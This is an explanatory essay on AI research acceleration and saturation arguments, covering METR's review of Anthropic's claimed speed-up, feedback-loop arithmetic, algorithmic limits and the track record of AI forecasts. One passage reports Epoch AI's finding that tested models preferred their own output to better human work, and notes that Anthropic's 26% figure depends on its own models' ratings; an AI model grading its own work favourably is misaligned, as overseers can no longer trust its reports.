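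Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more for the cause than for the pace.

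### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI automation rather than more compute.

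In August, the company publicly said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed their early warning threshold, but agreed that the models' catastrophic risks were low.

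On November 10, an amended securities filing stated that Anthropic had met the acceleration threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore adds little to the measurements. They don't establish whether the pace has doubled either, since METR's interval extends well above and below a factor of two.

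### What else could have doubled the pace

If AI did cause the whole increase, it must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra reasons that overall progress depends on training compute as well as software, so doubling its pace would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must rise by the square of that, to 4 to 9 times its previous level. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which increases the labour needed, and Cotra's rough estimate for the present is about 10 times.

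That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report, but METR's trial showed that such reports can be very inaccurate. Neither number was measured directly, which makes their agreement less meaningful.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. When researchers get faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress then takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice as much if research compute doubles too. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself rule this out, because experiments also use compute.

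*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's series of notes, suggests a different cause for Anthropic's speedup in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. Epoch AI's index has risen faster since 2024, at first because of OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, so each company seems to have sped up once. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's earlier jump. This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, and it saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not.

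### The same models on Epoch AI's own work

All these estimates of pace rely heavily on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

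In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's 26% figure, which depends on ratings from its own models.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index. Since the index doesn't reflect this difference, it could also be a poor measure of how fast research ability is growing. These results are compatible with METR's, because an AI that needs a person to choose the idea and reject a poor first attempt can still save that person a lot of time on the work in between. But the model of an intelligence explosion depends on AI replacing that person entirely, which an AI with these limitations can't do.

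### How a fizzle would look

AI very probably speeds up AI research now, at least where the work is well specified. Nobody has yet shown that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups. A single improvement in training methods or large gain from coding agents would also double the pace of progress and then leave it steady. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

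Fast early progress also would not show whether an intelligence explosion was under way. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer, yet the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. Progress slows from the start, but for most of the year it would be hard to distinguish from an explosion.

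The clearest sign of a fizzle would be software doublings taking longer while AI does more of the research. If Claude came to lead most of Anthropic's research in 2027 but progress stayed at twice the old rate or fell back towards it, harder ideas or a shortage of experiments would be offsetting all the extra labour. If the pace instead rose to three or four times the old rate without faster growth in compute for training and experiments, that would be good evidence of a feedback loop.

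Even then, we would not know how close the software was to the limit set by its chips. Forethought expects that training an AI able to do all AI research will take orders of magnitude more computation than a person's brain uses while they grow up. That suggests software could become much more efficient, but the comparison is too rough to predict when it would reach the limit.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could make progress seem to slow, while extra chips could make acceleration seem to continue after it had stopped. A better measure than benchmark scores would be the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, tracked alongside the compute spent on research. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the public version of its assessment leaves them out.

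## When a saturation argument can be trusted

People usually have to judge a saturation argument before anyone has measured the curve it describes. In the cases so far, a few questions would have helped separate the arguments that held from those that failed, though each question could have misled someone in at least one case.

### Proved limits and unbeaten records

The most useful check on a saturation argument is whether someone has proved that the limit exists or people have only failed to get past it. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better. Within about a week, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba found a much faster method.

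Scientific American illustrates Karatsuba's multiplication method with 12 × 34. The school method uses four small products (1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4). Karatsuba's uses three (1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21). The 3 counts the hundreds, the 8 counts the ones, and 21 − 3 − 8 = 10 counts the tens, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. For n-digit numbers, repeatedly splitting the numbers in half and applying this method cuts the number of steps from n² to about n^1.58.

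In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that two n-bit numbers could be multiplied in about n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* confirmed this. Experts widely believed that no algorithm could do better, but nobody had proved it. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 included an algorithm that takes about n·(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a tiny positive number.

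Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, gives ε as 2^−182 in the first version. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* that open-source contributors have since checked the algorithm in Lean and raised ε to 2^−14.38. For numbers a trillion bits long, even the larger value saves less than 0.02% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. Harvey still considers the advance enormous, because all the work since 1971 had removed only a factor of about log log n, and any fixed positive power of log n eventually outgrows log log n.

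The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, now has a limit of the other kind. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about N log N operations for N samples. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that no method can do better if it never multiplies by a constant larger than 1. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that on November 24 OpenAI published two results without that restriction. They concern linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two earlier values by any constants and adds them. About N·√(log N) steps are enough, and no linear circuit can manage with substantially fewer. For a million samples, this replaces a factor of roughly 20 with one of roughly 4.5, so a linear circuit can reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of four or five, ignoring constants.

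A forecaster can rely on that limit in a way that nobody could rely on n log n for multiplication. But the limit holds only for what the model counts, and real programs also spend time moving data. Several arguments in earlier sections applied a true theorem too widely. Minsky and Papert's theorem covered networks with fixed features, and the data processing inequality limits what a learner can find out about the world, not how well it can play chess.

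Unproved beliefs can also be too hopeful. The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as some power of n, which must be at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. The best known power was 2.376 by 1990, and researchers took another 34 years to reach 2.371. Extrapolating this record would have suggested very little further improvement. Many theorists expected the true value to be 2, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" in this, for which he had never seen a strong argument. In October OpenAI achieved a power of 2.25, and in November it proved that this is the minimum. For n = 10,000, n^2.25 is ten times n².

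Between those two results, three mathematicians showed that the October approach could never get below 2.25. As Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, this was a limit on one approach, and others might have done better. This time, the approach's limit turned out to be the limit for every approach. At 2.37 the two limits had been different, and the long stall there was evidence about the methods people were using.

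### Conditions that someone can change

Nearly every saturation argument holds something fixed, so we should ask what that is and whether anyone has the means and motive to change it. The 2023 forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this point about scaling laws, which it treats as facts about particular architectures and training methods. The speech models that levelled off were of a fixed size, and researchers could simply train a larger one.

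Motive matters because a rational agent will look for a way around whatever is holding it back. Uranium bricks, as Yudkowsky puts it, won't try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod after an engineer inserts it. AI companies have a motive to get around obstacles because they earn more if they succeed. Sometimes the easiest way is to change the task. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots that navigate by barcodes on the floor, so they don't need a human worker's eyesight.

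Having a motive to solve a problem doesn't guarantee a solution, though. Chip makers had every reason to keep lowering transistor voltage after 2005, but they couldn't do it without too much leakage. The forum post also went too far in predicting that neither computing power nor data would limit progress much, a claim one commenter called extreme. Since then, developers have kept increasing training compute about fivefold a year, an expense that would be hard to explain if better algorithms were enough.

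### Where the scale ends

A percentage score has to level off, but what people want may or may not level off with it. In checkers it does, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, as Schaeffer's team proved in 2007. A program that never makes a losing mistake therefore can't improve its result against an equally good opponent. In chess, the growing number of draws flattened the top programs' ratings even though their search was still finding better moves.

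Switching to a scale with no maximum can be just as misleading. The length of task a model can finish has no theoretical maximum, but it would still be limited if the rate of unrepaired errors could not fall below some level above zero.

### The distance to the limit

A real limit may be too far away to affect anyone. Perfect play is a limit on chess skill, but it is far enough above human play that Deep Blue could beat the world champion without reaching it. A proposed limit can also turn out to be false without changing what computers can do. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists used as the basis for many other limits, states roughly that the number of steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false.

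Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind this result runs an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables. That number has nearly 40,000 digits, so no computer could store a puzzle large enough to benefit. Refuting the hypothesis therefore did not undermine predictions based on it about which puzzles a computer would solve next year. Those predictions might still have been wrong, because the hypothesis concerns the hardest cases. The travelling salesman problem is also hard in the worst case, yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities.

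When an input grows exponentially, the distance to a limit is best measured in years. A limit a thousand times above the present level is 4.3 years away if the input grows fivefold a year, and 17 years away if it grows 1.5-fold a year.

### Output that becomes input

Most saturation arguments assume that people supply the input from outside. That was true of chess, where a stronger program did not design the next processor. If the output adds to the input, falling returns no longer imply slower progress, but feedback alone doesn't guarantee acceleration either. Suppose each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size, and each of those leads to k more. For k below 1, the total is

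1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Only at 1 or above does the total grow without limit.

Fermi's reactor in Chicago went through this sequence, with neutrons in place of improvements. Each time the operators drew a control rod out a little further, k rose, and the neutron level climbed and then settled at a higher value. After the last pull, the level kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, until Fermi shut the reactor down.

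The doubling was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on its delays as well as on k. In AI the delays include training runs that take months and chip factories that take years to build. The quality of what is fed back matters too. Language models got worse when they were trained on their own unchecked text.

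### Claims with a date

The claim that returns will diminish is nearly always true, so it is almost useless for forecasting. An argument becomes informative when it includes a rate and a date. Later researchers could check Lohn and Musser's forecast about the 3.4-month doubling and Kaplan and colleagues' prediction of where their own trend would break, but nobody can check Sumner's remark about superintelligence.

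A bad model can still produce a precise date. A 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which did not happen.

### Trends and their causes

These questions don't resolve a deeper disagreement about whether to trust a measured trend or a theory when the two conflict. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated self-improving AI with Yudkowsky in 2008, relies on what psychologists call the outside view. A forecaster taking this view looks at measured trends and a reference class of similar past cases, and expects the new case to go about as they did, rather than reasoning about its internal workings.

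Yudkowsky's objection draws on the Lucas critique. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that governments could not rely on inflation to create jobs, because workers and firms would come to expect higher prices and behave differently. Yudkowsky's broader version is that a trend lasts only as long as whatever produces it. In the reactor example, every earlier pull of the rod had ended in a plateau, so an observer with only the graph would have predicted another. Fermi knew what was causing the plateaus and announced beforehand that the next pull would not produce one.

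The outside view and the Lucas critique can each support either the sceptics or the believers.

| | Against a saturation argument | For a saturation argument |
|---|---|---|
| Outside view | Test loss followed its measured curve from small models up to GPT-4, whatever people expected | Research productivity has fallen in chips and in medicine, so it will probably fall in AI |
| Lucas critique | Reasoning training changed what drove progress in 2024, so the older trend was a poor guide | Willingness to pay for more chips drove the 3.4-month doubling, and it couldn't keep rising at that pace |

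Hanson used past data to predict faster growth, not stagnation. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson expected an economy with machine workers to double in size somewhere between every month and every year, compared with about every couple of decades now.

The weak point of the outside view is the choice of reference class. AI research might resemble chip design, where each doubling took only slightly more effort than the last, or computer chess, where each doubling took more than twice as much effort as the last. If it resembles chip design, we would expect AI doing its own research to speed up, and if it resembles chess, to slow down. We can't tell from the data on chips or chess which one AI research resembles.

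The Lucas critique, by contrast, is too easy to use, because causes are always changing and anyone can cite that to dismiss a trend they dislike. Fermi had a calculation, and nobody has a comparable one for AI research. It is therefore sensible to keep to the measured trend until someone can name the cause that has changed and has some evidence of the direction of its effect. By that standard, reasoning models were a good reason to abandon the earlier trend within months, since OpenAI published the scores along with the method. The prospect of AI doing all AI research is a good reason to widen the range of forecasts, but so far a weak reason to favor either end of that range.

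### The arguments scored

| Argument | Claim | Premise that held | Premise that failed or is untested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper search in chess | Extra plies soon stop helping | Gain per ply falls | Gains end below the best humans | Right about returns, wrong about what mattered |
| Longer thinking | Fixed knowledge soon runs out | Parameters don't change | Few useful consequences remain | Mostly wrong where answers can be checked |
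| More data | The learner's design becomes the limit | True at a fixed size | Model size stays fixed | Wrong over the ranges tested |
| Shortage of text | Developers run out of public text | Supply is finite | Early estimates of usable text | Open until about 2032 |
| Overfitting | Larger models get worse | Too much flexibility hurts | Parameters measure flexibility | Wrong |
| The 2022 wall | Scaling is near diminishing returns | Scaling laws are only observations | The disappointing models had enough training text | Wrong about GPT-4, right that size alone isn't enough |
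| Learning from own output | A system stalls near its starting level | Unchecked text adds no information | Nothing outside checks the output | Right without a check, wrong with a good one |
| Compounding errors | Long answers almost always fail | Errors multiply | Errors stay constant and unrepaired | Wrong for current systems |
| Cost of compute | The 3.4-month doubling must end | Costs outgrow any budget | Large increases in compute would matter much less afterwards | Right about the trend, wrong about what followed |
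| Self-improvement | Each round achieves less | Ideas get harder to find | Added research effort can't keep up | Undecided |
| Integer multiplication | n log n steps is the minimum | None: nobody had proved a minimum | The best known method is the best possible | Wrong, with no practical effect yet |
| Fourier transform | About N·√(log N) steps is the minimum | Proved for linear circuits | Steps determine real running time | Right within the model |

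The premise that returns diminish was nearly always correct. When a saturation argument failed, it was usually because a second premise, often unstated, was wrong about what would stay fixed or where the curve would flatten.

### Why the failure rate looks too high

That table can't give a reliable failure rate, because it isn't a random sample. People remember the forecast that a computer would need a hundred years to win at Go, but they rarely quote the engineers who correctly expected processor speeds to stop rising, because a correct forecast of a limit soon becomes ordinary technical knowledge. Suppose 60 of 100 saturation arguments are right, and people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. A list compiled from memory would then contain 20 failures and 6 successes, a failure rate of 77% when the true rate is 40%.

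The choice of inputs adds to the problem, because researchers keep measuring the ones that keep working. Text, model size and search therefore have long published curves. Programmers in the 1980s also tried to make expert systems more capable by adding hand-written rules, but most of them gave up when more rules stopped helping, so there is no scaling law for that approach.

The historical record of unproved mathematical limits is biased toward broken ones. One faster algorithm can refute such a limit, but confirming it takes a proof about every possible algorithm, which is usually far harder. The record therefore contains many broken limits and few confirmed ones, even if most of the unbroken ones are true. Reversals also get more attention. From the October release, Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, picks out a result about quantum computers that was the opposite of what most experts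 expected, but also a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, which hardly anyone had doubted. Harvey remarks that most of the results were "at least supposed to be true", unlike the one on multiplication.

Three of the failures in the table also share a cause, so they are closer to one surprise than to three independent ones. When developers began training models to reason at length in 2024, they undermined the arguments about thinking time, compounding errors and the limits of human text.

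Remembering only some forecasts can favour sceptics too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. A list of such failed forecasts would make nearly every saturation argument look right. To estimate how often either side is right, someone would have to collect forecasts before knowing how they turned out, and then score all of them.

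## Slowdown forecasts and their use in planning

A fairer record comes from contests and surveys in which people write down forecasts and someone later scores all of them. Few include a direct question about whether AI progress will slow down, but the numbers people predicted show how fast they expected progress to be.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four tests each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per test. One test was MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems from Steinhardt's group. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them.

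| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam-style questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. The average payout was about $20 per question, which may have discouraged careful work. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, and Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a MATH score above 50.3% even in 2026.

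"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" also made a saturation argument. It noted that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms. The reasoning was sound, but better methods arrived quickly. Google's Minerva raised the score from 7% to 50% by combining a large model with extra training on mathematical text and a majority vote among many answers.

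*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored the next round of forecasts. Accuracy on MATH had reached 69.6%, near the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted a year earlier, and Metaculus forecasters did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters were still too low on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% against GPT-4's score of 86.4%. Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems should already give about 74%. Before predicting a slowdown, a forecaster should at least work out what the known methods would achieve together.

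Not every forecasting contest shows forecasters underestimating AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that on a more varied set of AI questions, the Metaculus crowd did only slightly better than chance, and its largest errors had no clear pattern.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in the questions' subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

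| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results weren't independent, since they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Still, a planner who relied on the superforecasters would have considered that improvement very unlikely.

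The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, so their success is only modest evidence for relying on trends in AI.

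The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views about risks by 2100, so a good short-term record is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to believe.

### An expert panel overtaken by events

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, the institute's monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The 277 experts in its second round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Several of the panel's forecasts are already out of date.

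| Question | Survey date | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task with 80% success, on METR's measure | Apr–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Aug–Sept 2025 | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

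The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the score predicted for 2030, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, but together they had already solved three different problems.

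The second forecast was nearly out of date before the survey ended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened on April 20. METR published the new result, for Anthropic's Mythos, three days before the survey closed.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Many panelists who gave low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of them in 25 years. Forecasting from that rate assumes that whoever works on the problems will be no more capable than before. Others argued that current models could only apply known techniques, or that AI would need entirely new architectures. Some gave a better reason, that the rules delay any prize for at least two years after publication. A panelist could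 therefore have expected rapid progress in mathematics and still given a low forecast.

Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement that it had "full confidence" in the proof. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of this kind. Over 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054.

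*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites that second survey and also examines Todd's own errors. As a LEAP panelist, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. In early 2025, Todd did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier rate, and often chose a number halfway between the two. This meant forecasting a partial slowdown without a specific reason to expect one.

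### People who expected rapid progress

Forecasters who expected rapid progress made errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) went further and described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later checked the scenario's first year.

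| Prediction for 2025 | Source | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | Survey | 62% | 82% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues | Survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Same test, by mid-2025 | AI 2027 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
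| OpenAI's annualised revenue | AI 2027 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | Survey | 2% | about 0.6% |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave an estimate of 70% to 90%. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than most expert forecasts underestimated it. These forecasters had an interest in the result because they were grading their own predictions, though they published the individual items.

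### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Ford announced the same year that it would carry passengers in cars without steering wheels in 2021, but it did not do so.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September and graded four as misses, including Hinton's. The site tracks "the loudest public predictions", so we can infer little about forecasters in general from this failure rate. Another miss was a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic by September 2026, so the prediction was off by less than a year there.

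Hinton's forecast treated a radiologist's job as a single task, reading scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. Early forecasts for driverless cars were also wrong about capability, because driving safely requires handling rare situations almost without error. Once the cars work, companies still have to expand city by city. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panelist who expects slower adoption than the average expert compares adoption to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly.

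These cases suggest that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how fast others will adopt it, but the evidence is mixed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected people to use AI in 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

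People bought AI and used it as an assistant faster than forecasters expected. Predictions were too early mainly when they required a machine to take over a whole job, particularly one where mistakes are dangerous. Forecasts about politics may be less accurate than both of these kinds. Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

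### How plans assume a slowdown

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a plan can assume slow change without assuming that AI itself stops improving. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products people build with them and from the adoption of those products. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades because adoption depends on how fast people and institutions can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour making society more resilient over policies designed for a sudden arrival of superintelligence.

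The premise that AI adoption is slow because institutions must change first fits radiology and driverless cars. It's weaker where few institutions have to change. A criminal can use a new model to find software flaws as soon as it is available, and an AI company can use one in its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 team calculated that if progress continued at 65% of their scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for an expected slowdown in the growth of training compute and the number of researchers, which delayed the period by at most a year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

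In November the group moved its forecast dates again, this time earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters in the group now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. This is a large revision to base mainly on one report, especially since METR's estimate was so uncertain.

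In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, using a roughly similar definition. With forecasts this far apart, official studies cover several possible outcomes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes it as plausible that progress by 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate. An OECD study of the same period includes these three scenarios and a fourth in which progress stalls. Planners can test a policy against each scenario, but they need probabilities to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

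Published percentages are easy to misread as the probabilities of the scenarios. LEAP's first report gave 28% for a slow-progress scenario and 23% for a rapid one, but experts were predicting what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. If progress turns out to be moderate, some panelists will still call it slow, so the expected share can be far from the probability. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute corrected its text after critics pointed this out.

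### Two decisions from one forecast

Suppose a water company must decide whether to replace old control software that a more capable AI could help attackers break into. The numbers here are invented. The company estimates a 70% chance that AI progress will slow down enough to keep the old software safe. Replacing it costs $10 million. If progress continues and the company hasn't replaced it, an attack will cost $100 million.

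Without the replacement, the expected loss is 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million. That is three times the cost of preparing, so the company should replace the software even though it thinks a slowdown is more likely than not. If q is the probability of a slowdown, C the cost of preparing and L the loss that preparation would prevent, preparing is worthwhile as long as

q < 1 − C/L

which here means below 90%. If the new software would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold falls to 80%. If it would prevent only a third, the threshold is 70% and the decision is a toss-up. The company might therefore learn more from testing the new software than from commissioning another AI forecast.

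For a power company considering a $100 million plant to supply data centres, the main danger is the opposite one. If demand for AI keeps growing, the plant brings in $130 million, a profit of $30 million. If growth stalls, the company recovers only $20 million and loses $80 million. Building is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × 30 > q × 80

which requires q to be below about 27%. At 70%, the company should expect to lose $47 million on average.

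Instead of building a plant now, a company could pay $5 million for land and a grid connection, then decide in a year. Suppose there is a 30% chance that growth continues, the company will know by then whether it has, and the delay reduces a successful plant's profit from $30 million to $25 million. The expected gain is 0.3 × 25 − 5, or $2.5 million, so paying for the option to build makes sense even though building now doesn't.

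Neither company's choice would change if the probability of a slowdown were 60% or 80% instead of 70%. But they care about different kinds of slowdown. The water company needs to know what attackers will be able to do with AI, and the power company needs to know how much computing customers will pay for. A single probability that "AI will slow down" could be badly wrong for either.

### Signals that should change a plan

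Planners should decide in advance which measurements would change their plans, because it is easy to find reasons to ignore a surprising result. The thresholds in the last column are suggestions, and planners should adjust them to their own decisions.

| Signal | Measurement | Recent value | Sign of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability rises more slowly | Yearly gain of the best models on Epoch AI's capability index | 14 points | Under 7 points for a year |
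| Results stop getting much cheaper | Yearly fall in the price of matching an earlier score | About thirtyfold | Under threefold |
| Customers stop spending more | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion in July 2026 | Slower growth than AI investment for two quarters |
| AI's help with coding levels off | Time for the coding speed-up, minus 1, to double | About 5 months | Over 10 months |
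| Adoption stalls | Share of cases in the planner's field that AI completes without a human check | Varies by field | No rise for a year while test scores improve |

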